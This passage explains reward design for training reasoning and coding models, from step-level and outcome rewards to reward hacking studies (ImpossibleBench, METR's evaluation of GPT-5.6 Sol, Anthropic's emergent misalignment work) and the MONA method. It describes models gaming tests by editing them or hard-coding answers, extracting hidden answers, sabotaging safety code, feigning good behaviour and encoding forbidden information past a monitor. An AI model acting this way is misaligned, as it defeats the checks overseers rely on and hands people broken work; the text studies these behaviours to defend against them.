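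The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train the reasoning models that it presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then gave solution i a credit of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. Each right solution then gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, regardless of what that token contributed.

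### A right answer from a wrong step

Suppose the problem asks what it costs to seed a garden of 3 by 6 metres if seed costs 2 dollars per square metre. A model writes three steps:

| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| The sides add up to 3 + 6 = 9 metres. | none | 1 |
| The area is twice that, 18 square metres. | none | 0 |
| The seed costs 18 × 2 = 36 dollars. | 1 | 1 |

The answer is right, but only because 2 × (3 + 6) happens to equal 3 × 6. For a garden of 3 by 5 metres, the same rule would give 32 dollars instead of 30. The outcome reward strengthens all three steps, including the false rule, and only failures on other gardens can weaken that rule again. The process reward identifies the faulty step at once, but a person or program that knows how to calculate an area has to judge each step.

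### The early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Human annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, if there was one. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so the garden solution would have scored 1, 0, 0.

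From these labels, Uesato and colleagues trained a *step scorer*, a model that predicts whether the steps so far are correct. They also trained an *outcome scorer*, which predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right. They then measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step:

| Training | Chosen from 96 solutions by | Wrong answers | Wrong step despite right answer |
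|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

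Training on final answers alone gave nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but far more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. The results in the last two rows are too close to tell apart. The 3.8 percent figure would be 0.5 percent if both raters had to find a mistake and 7.1 percent if one was enough.

The outcome scorer did so well because its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to GSM8K.

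The reinforcement from the step scorer was myopic. At each step, the model proposed 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there, for at most 15 steps. It then learned to imitate the result. Since the method never added up the scores, the model could not gain by writing more steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. Their annotators labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To make each label more informative, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but were rated highly by the current scorer. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made training on the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

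The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it reached 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome scorer and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The step and outcome scorers had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small scorers on identical solutions, using the large step scorer to label them. The small scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

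### Selecting answers and training on scores

Lightman and colleagues did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They had it write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the scorer to choose among them. The scorer's errors do limited damage here because the model has not learned to write what the scorer overrates. In reinforcement learning, the model would learn to do so, since each update makes highly scored text more common.

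The method of combining the step scores also matters. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the steps' probabilities of being correct. If the garden solution's steps scored 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, their product would be 0.09, while a correct two-step solution scoring 0.98 and 0.97 would get 0.95. Adding a step can never raise the product, because no probability is larger than 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards instead, which would give the flawed solution 2.00 and the correct one 1.95. The flawed solution would score higher because it has an extra step.

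### Padding with trivial steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 24.9 percent of the MATH test problems. Training on a reward for right answers raised this to 30.58 percent. When they added a step scorer's scores to that reward, accuracy fell to 11.16 percent within the first pass through the training data.

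The model had learned to pad its replies with extra steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and then steps of a single word or emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole reply received 146.42 points, while a correct answer was worth only 5.

This is the same problem as the bicycle riding in circles, since each trivial step earns points and the model can then write another. The scorer was not entirely wrong, because it had learned from automatic labels that marked a step correct if another model could get from there to the right answer in at least one of eight attempts. "Understand pattern" passes that test because it doesn't stop the other model from reaching the answer. The score therefore rewards harmless steps, even if they don't help solve the problem as the trainer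 wants.

Gao and colleagues tried two familiar remedies, subtracting a constant for each step and dividing each score by the number of steps, but neither reliably removed the incentive. With either one, a solution that repeated its last sentence many times could still receive a higher total than the original.

### Capping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and caps the result at zero:

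reward for step k = min(scoreₖ − η, 0)

No step can now earn a positive reward, so no loop can either. A trivial step that scores above the threshold earns 0, and a bad step loses points. But these penalties can teach the model to give up, just as punishment could drive the robot in the maze into the pit. Suppose a model makes a genuine attempt at a hard problem in three steps, each with a reward of −0.3, and has a 10 percent chance of earning the 5 points for a right answer. Its average return is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so it would do better by giving up at once.

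*Delta* rewards each step except the last two with its score minus the next step's score. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for the answer. When these rewards are summed over a whole solution, every step score except the first cancels, much as in potential-based shaping, so adding trivial steps after the first does not increase the total.

But the training update does not use that total. It credits a step with the rewards from that step onwards, which Gao and colleagues prove to be

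credit for step k = scoreₖ + reward for the final answer

Delta subtracts each step's score from the reward for the previous step, not from the reward for the step itself. In effect, the model chooses each step for that step's own score and the eventual answer reward, ignoring the scores of later steps. A model that is ready to answer gets no step score for doing so, but it can get one by writing another trivial step first and still collect the answer reward afterwards. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because a trivial step then scores at most 0.

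The measurements fit this reasoning, though the differences are small. Clip alone reached 30.30 percent, Delta alone 30.68 and the two together 31.44. Gao and colleagues then compared the combination with the answer reward alone on six models of up to 7 billion parameters. When the models always wrote their most probable next token, the combination changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points. When they sampled tokens at random, it raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The repairs stopped the padding, but the step scores added little to accuracy.

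### Crediting a solution by its weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attributed the problem to summing the step scores. Researchers who use step scores to select among answers usually judge a solution by its lowest score, so Cheng and colleagues trained on the lowest score too. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets a return equal to that score, and every later step gets 0. The steps before w get the same return as w because they led to the mistake.

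In practice, they multiply each score by a weight and leave the rest of the training program unchanged:

weight of step i = e^(−scoreᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(−scoreⱼ/T) over all steps j)

With T at 0.1, the value they used, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score if it is well below the rest.

Here is what four solutions to the garden problem receive under each kind of credit, excluding any reward for the answer. The scores are invented, and the threshold for Clip is 0.8.

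| Solution | Sum | Clip | Delta | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, two steps (0.98, 0.97) | 1.95 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The same with ten trivial steps (0.90 each) in between | 10.95 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Flawed, three steps (0.95, 0.10, 0.95) | 2.00 | −0.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Only "Thank you" (0.90) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Weakest-step credit gives a model nothing to gain by looping, since an extra step can lower the minimum score but never raise it. For the same reason, it favours shorter responses. A response that says only "Thank you" would score higher than an honest attempt at a hard problem whose weakest step scores 0.5.

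Cheng and colleagues saw both effects. With summed scores, training collapsed by the 25th update, and accuracy later fell below that of the untrained model. The model learned to write the preliminary thinking, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it could make mistakes. With weakest-step credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. But in every run that used step scores alone, the model eventually produced replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or an empty reply. Each step's score is based only on the text up to that point, so it cannot reflect that no solution follows.

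Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this. The table gives average accuracy across five sets of competition-level problems for the main model, which had 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Final answers on all problems | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, weakest-step credit | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus final answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

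Training with step scores also reached the accuracy of the outcome reward on MATH in about 30 percent of the updates. The advantage in the last row is less solid than it looks because it comes mostly from one set, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for the other two rewards. On the other four sets, the average accuracies of the three rewards are within 0.7 points of each other. The mixture still had the best average on all three models that Cheng and colleagues trained.

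The answer check could also miss bad solutions. In one run with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer. The check passed them, the step scorer did not penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

Trivial steps are a problem because a score for correctness does not measure progress. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure it with a second language model, which they call a *prover*. The prover tries to finish the solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. The reward for the step is the change in its success rate:

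A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

Here μ is the prover, V^μ(s) is its chance of success from the text s, and Q^μ(s, a) is that chance after step a is added. A step that raises the chance from 60 to 90 percent gets a reward of 0.3. A step that restates the question leaves the chance unchanged and gets a reward of 0.

The formula is an advantage because it subtracts the value of the state from the value of the action. The advantages in the corridor compared each action with the best one available, so they were never positive. This formula compares a step with what the prover would do on average, so a good step can earn a positive reward.

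Summed over a whole solution, these rewards would be potential-based, with the prover's chance of success as the potential, so a loop would earn nothing. But Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress:

credit = Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

where π is the model in training, Q^π is its own chance of reaching the right answer after the step, and α sets the weight of progress. As with Delta, the model is myopic about the extra reward and far-sighted about the answer. The guarantee for potential-based shaping therefore does not apply, and a prover that ranks steps badly can make a worse step look better.

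This reward also doesn't depend on whether a step is true. In the garden problem, the false rule produces the correct area, and a prover that continues from "18 square metres" will probably reach the right answer, so the step earns a positive reward. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they want step rewards to lead to right answers and think a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find them. A designer who wants solutions that pupils can learn from would need a different reward.

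### Which provers are informative

The model in training cannot usefully act as its own prover. Its credit would then be

Q^π + α(Q^π − V^π) = (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π

V^π is the same for every step the model could take from a given point, so it does not affect how those steps compare. This leaves only the outcome reward, scaled up.

A very strong prover is unsuitable for another reason. It can solve the problem from almost any point, so hardly any step changes its chances of success. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's success rate itself as the reward, the model learned only to rephrase the question. A very weak prover is equally uninformative because it fails wherever it starts.

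They often built provers of intermediate strength by giving the model several attempts and counting a success if any of them worked. If the model succeeds with probability p, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance after a good step and a 5 percent chance after a poor one:

| Attempts | After the good step | After the poor step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
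| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 points |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 points |

Four attempts separate these steps best, and four also worked best in most of the researchers' searches. Their theorem gives two conditions for a useful prover. The prover must distinguish clearly between the steps the model proposes, and its ranking of them must not conflict too much with the model's own prospects. A weaker model can meet both conditions. A prover with 9 billion parameters helped a model with 27 billion more than a prover of the model's own size did.

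Setlur and colleagues trained a scorer to predict the prover's progress, so they did not have to run the prover at every step. On MATH problems, a search guided by this scorer was over 8 percent more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome scorer, and it needed less computation. Using the scorer as a training reward for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave over 7 percent higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. Earlier automatic process rewards had gained only 1 or 2 percent.

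One reason for the gain is that a failed solution can still contain good steps. An outcome reward makes the model less likely to repeat any of them, while a progress reward makes it more likely to repeat those that helped. After training, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

### DeepSeek's choice of outcome rewards

DeepSeek nevertheless decided against step scores. It trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with two equally weighted rewards, one for the right answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model also began to check and revise its work without any reward for doing so.

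*DeepSeek-R1* avoids learned scorers on reasoning tasks because models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the scorers to keep up takes a great deal of computation and complicates the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried process rewards early on and also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

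R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The outcome reward did not penalize either problem, because neither affects whether an answer is right. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. It also used learned scorers for general requests such as writing, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training with these scorers could lead to reward hacking.

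*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defends the decision more strongly, arguing that checkable answers make process rewards unnecessary. Outcome rewards were sufficient for R1-Zero, but Cheng and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues used process rewards to get similar or better results with less training. The guide also argues that self-correction would not have emerged if a reward had controlled every step, but this is a conjecture.

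Cheng and colleagues reply to DeepSeek that the hacking comes mainly from summing the step scores, and their stable training runs support this claim. Yet whenever they trained on step scores alone, their models still found a way to exploit the scorer, as DeepSeek had warned. Their reply is also limited by model size. Gao, Cheng, Setlur and their colleagues all trained models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, while R1's base model has 671 billion and was trained for far longer. A larger model trained for longer may find weaknesses in the scorer that a small one misses.

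### Newer sources of step scores

DeepSeek's difficulty with judging steps has led researchers to look for better ways to judge them. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step scorers generally fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to train a scorer that reads ordinary mathematical prose. These labels are more reliable than labels from another model, but a model could still exploit the scorer because it is learned.

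*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with a program. Each step uses an operation with a declared result type, and the program checks whether the result has that type. Persuasive wording cannot make the program accept an invalid step. A model can still write valid steps that don't help solve the problem, so giving a point for every passed check would again encourage it to add unnecessary steps.

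### Rewards for each turn of a long task

*TRACE* adds a reward for each turn of a long agent task, in which a language model might search for information or run a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that it is seldom clear whether a single action in such a task is correct. For example, a search that finds nothing may still have been sensible to try. The trainer therefore has to estimate an action's value from the task's final outcome.

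Giving the agent a point for every useful-looking search would create the same kind of loop as padding, and rewarding the change in the chance of success would again avoid it. But that change is harder to estimate than in mathematics because the result of a search depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of success before a search. Half the time the search finds a good page and the chance rises to 80 percent, and otherwise it drops to 30 percent. The search raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points on average, but a single run shows a gain of 30 or a loss of 20. The trainer would have to repeat the turn many times to see that searching was a good choice. To repeat a step in a half-written proof, the trainer only has to copy the text and continue from there. But if the agent has already sent an email or bought a ticket, the trainer cannot repeat the turn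 except in a simulation.

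## Coding agents: rewarding passed tests or approving single steps

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs programs over many turns. Programming seems well suited to outcome rewards because nobody has to judge each turn if a computer can run the finished program against a set of tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with an expected answer. Passing the tests is a measured result, but it is still only a proxy for the goal, which is software that also works on inputs nobody thought to test.

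### Two tests for one function

Suppose a shop wants a function that calculates the delivery charge for an order. The charge is 5 dollars if the order is under 50 dollars, and nothing otherwise. The trainer writes two tests, one for an order of 20 dollars and one for an order of 80, and gives a reward of 1 if the function passes both. A model might write any of these:

| Function | Order of 20 | Order of 80 | Order of 30 (not tested) | Reward |
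|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 5 below 50 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Return 5 if the order is exactly 20, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Charge 5 below 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The function that checks for an order of exactly 20 just returns the two expected answers. The one with a limit of 25 is a genuine attempt with a mistake. Both would charge nothing for delivery on a 30-dollar order, and both earn the same reward as the correct function.

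Now suppose the model writes 16 functions, and training credits each one by comparing its reward with the rewards of the others, as DeepSeek did for mathematics. If 3 follow the description, 5 cheat by returning the tests' expected answers and 8 fail, every function that passes gets a credit of 1 and every failure gets −1. The 5 cheating functions together get more credit than the 3 correct ones. On a harder problem, the model might not write any correct functions. If 2 of the 16 pass by cheating and the others fail, those 2 get a credit of 2.65 each, because this method gives more credit to a success when successes are rare.

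A third test, for an order of 30, would catch both faulty functions, but a model that can read the tests can add a third answer to its list. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modern agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, sometimes against explicit instructions.

Training does not always teach a model to cheat, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured cheating as the gap between programs' scores on an exploitable checker and on a secure one. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and no training run within the budget produced a high rate of cheating. Many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests had missed, like the delivery function with the wrong limit.

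### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Honest mistakes and cheats can get the same score, so counting cheats requires tests that no program can pass without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such tests by changing two existing collections of coding tasks: LiveCodeBench, which contains short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which contains real bugs in large open-source projects.

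They used two kinds of change. A *one-off* change alters one expected answer. For example, a test for the delivery function might require a charge of 3 dollars on the 80-dollar order even though the description says delivery is free. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the function would have to return both 0 and 3 for the same order. A language model wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, the researchers then discarded any changed task whose tests still passed with the original repair or with no repair.

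The agents were told to follow the description when it disagreed with the tests, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They could still read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. An agent's *cheating rate* is the share of impossible tasks it passed, ideally 0.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including writing code that detected the test inputs.

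Small changes to the agents' circumstances had large effects. These figures are for the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to flag the task and stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
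| An option to flag the task and stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero for every model but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks and kept agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code to recognise them. Feedback after failed submissions raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 percent.

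Other language models that checked the agents' work afterwards caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench.

Most real tasks have an honest solution, so these rates do not predict how often the same models cheat in ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues tested finished models from 2025 without changing their training, so the experiment cannot show which rewards led them to cheat. But the agents were told to put the description ahead of the tests, so their high scores could not come from reasonably guessing that the tests were right and the description was wrong.

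### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating affects the people who measure a model as well as those who train it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day, and calculates the horizon from its successes and failures.

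In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted as cheating any exploitation of faults in the test environment and any strategy that the task had ruled out. The rate it detected was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

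| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as failures can also mislead, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

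The 270-hour figure is right if the task goal is to pass the test. In METR's usual method, the goal is a legitimate solution, so someone has to read the attempts and decide which ones broke the rules. A trainer who wants to reward only honest solutions has to do the same for far more attempts.

METR was also somewhat reassured because the model misbehaved fairly openly, and because OpenAI had avoided training it on its written reasoning, monitored the model's use within the company and told METR about incidents. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to cheat much less, because it might have learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

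### Cheating in training and behaviour elsewhere

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn other kinds of misbehaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through extra documents or instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with users who had harmful aims and to feign good behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of cases.

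None of this other behaviour had earned a reward. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent. When the researchers instead told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat but did not develop the other misbehaviour. This suggests that the harm came partly from how the model interpreted cheating, not only from the reward. Because the researchers chose exploitable environments and told the model about the cheats, the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

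OpenAI describes a related tendency, which it calls *reward-seeking*, in which a model forms an idea of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it expects that grader to reward. OpenAI reports that several leading models reason during training about what the grader will reward, without being specially prompted to. Such a model could do honest work when it expects a careful grader and cheat when it expects a careless one, so good behaviour under careful grading would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

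In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Its earlier pre-release checks had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a security exercise with no permitted solution, which applies the idea behind ImpossibleBench to a different kind of task.

### Approving one step at a time

In one of the exploits that METR saw, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Such a submission doesn't solve the task, but it can help a later one pass. Training a far-sighted learner can reinforce these early submissions, because the steps before a pass also get credit for the reward.

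Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose to remove that reason with *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). After each action, an *overseer* (a person, a program or another model) predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what it later leads to. The training program adds this *approval* to any immediate reward, treats the action as if it were a complete run, and updates the agent on that sum alone. The next action then gets its own update.

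For the first action of a run, the two methods calculate credit as follows:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + approval of action 1

The agent can still carry out a long plan, but each step has to earn approval when the agent takes it. TAMER similarly combined a myopic learner with a trainer who thinks ahead, for simple tasks. Scoring each step, as in mathematics, still differs from MONA if the agent is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds later scores to the credit for earlier steps.

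Take a task with two steps, in which an agent writes tests for a function and then writes the function. The overseer scores the tests, and a computer measures the share of those same tests that the function passes. With invented scores and no discounting, the agent's choice of tests gets this credit:

| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's score | Share the function then passes | Credit under ordinary learning | Credit under MONA |
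|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One trivial test, repeated ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

An ordinary learner chooses the trivial tests because the gain from an easy next step outweighs the overseer's slight disapproval. Under MONA, the agent chooses the varied tests. The 0.6 for the function still counts, but it affects only how the agent writes functions, not how it writes tests.

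If the overseer had given both sets of tests 0.9, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. The agent would tend to keep its existing habit, while ordinary training would still push it towards the trivial tests. MONA can therefore prevent a cheat that the overseer cannot recognise, as long as the cheat does not increase the immediate reward and the agent does not already tend towards it.

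Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a diagram that shows which quantities affect which others. When a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence its present state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

### MONA's experiments

The researchers tested the two-step coding task on a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told it to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They had another copy of the model score each test on whether it was valid and correct, and deliberately left out how much of the problem the tests covered. Both training methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each ten times.

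After about 500 updates, the agent under ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, its only test used a list already in order, so a function that returned the list unchanged passed. This agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality tests that it never saw in training. The MONA agent wrote varied tests and a function that sorted. The design somewhat favoured the cheat, because the score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the function, and every function lost points for its length.

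In another task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality, but they built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

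The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher, although its summaries hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones and to infer the decision from the tone. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced this agent's performance but not the MONA agent's.

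The monitor apparently did not cause the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Longer runs took place in Camera Dropbox, a simulated grid of 4 by 4 cells with two boxes and a hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. Each box earns 1 point, and every move costs 0.01. A camera ends the run when it detects a box falling in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both. With neural-network agents, the released data give these results, as Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports:

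| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked when the agent blocked the camera every time at the start of training. The agent unlearned this in about as many updates as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. Without this result, a lower chance of discovering the cheat could by itself have explained MONA's success.

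The researchers also varied the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards flow back. Agents with a longer horizon cheated more often. But when the researchers added random errors to the approval, a one-step learner often failed the task, and a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without cheating. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe. The designer of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so they would have to guess a low number.

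In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but settled into ordinary bidding, as they did under MONA, so the experiment could not test whether MONA would prevent turn-taking.

### Can the agent outdo its overseer?

A MONA agent is limited by its overseer's foresight, because it won't learn to take a step if the overseer can't see why the step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent would have had difficulty learning it through MONA.

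But an agent can do better than its overseer would do alone. Suppose an agent has to make a slow program faster, and the overseer predicts its own chance of finishing the job after each possible first step:

| First step | Overseer's chance of finishing from there | Agent's chance of finishing from there |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a loop, the overseer's own choice | 50% | 55% |
| Store results that the program now recalculates | 70% | 75% |
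| Reorganise the data in an unfamiliar way | 10% | 95% |

The overseer did not think of storing results, so it would have rewritten the loop. When the agent proposes storing them, the overseer can see that this is better, and approval based on its predictions teaches the agent to do it. The same can happen at every later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. If approval equals the value under the best policy, the agent is optimal, because the sum of immediate reward and approval is then Q\*, which meets the ranking condition.

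In the example, the agent still misses the unfamiliar step, which would have succeeded 95 percent of the time. An overseer might recognise a good plan without being able to carry it out. It could then predict how well the agent would do from each state, rather than how well the overseer itself would do. If the overseer understands why the new arrangement of the data should be faster, it might put the chance of success at 80 percent and approve the step. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to often be the right way to construct approval, because judging a plan is usually easier than making one.

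The reply is plausible for many programming decisions, where an explanation or a small calculation can show the merit of an unexpected idea. It is weaker where the merit appears only after a long chain of consequences, which is also where the overseer is least able to tell a good idea from cheating. Ordinary training would find the unfamiliar arrangement if it worked, but it would just as readily find a first step that interfered with the program's timer and raised the measured success rate to 95 percent. MONA gives up such unexpected improvements to avoid this kind of cheating.

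The experiments do not settle how far an agent can surpass its overseer. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. In the coding task, the agent improved on the separate tests, but it was a capable model that had initially been instructed to program badly, so at least some of the improvement probably came from recovering old skills.

Heath tried learned approval. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did what the designer wanted in only 11.9 percent of runs. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is likely, since the agent had 1,536 steps of practice compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that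 seldom gets one box into the hole will seldom get two in, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The overseer also had a classifier for recognising cheating, and MONA is supposed to work without one.

### How much the overseer may know about results

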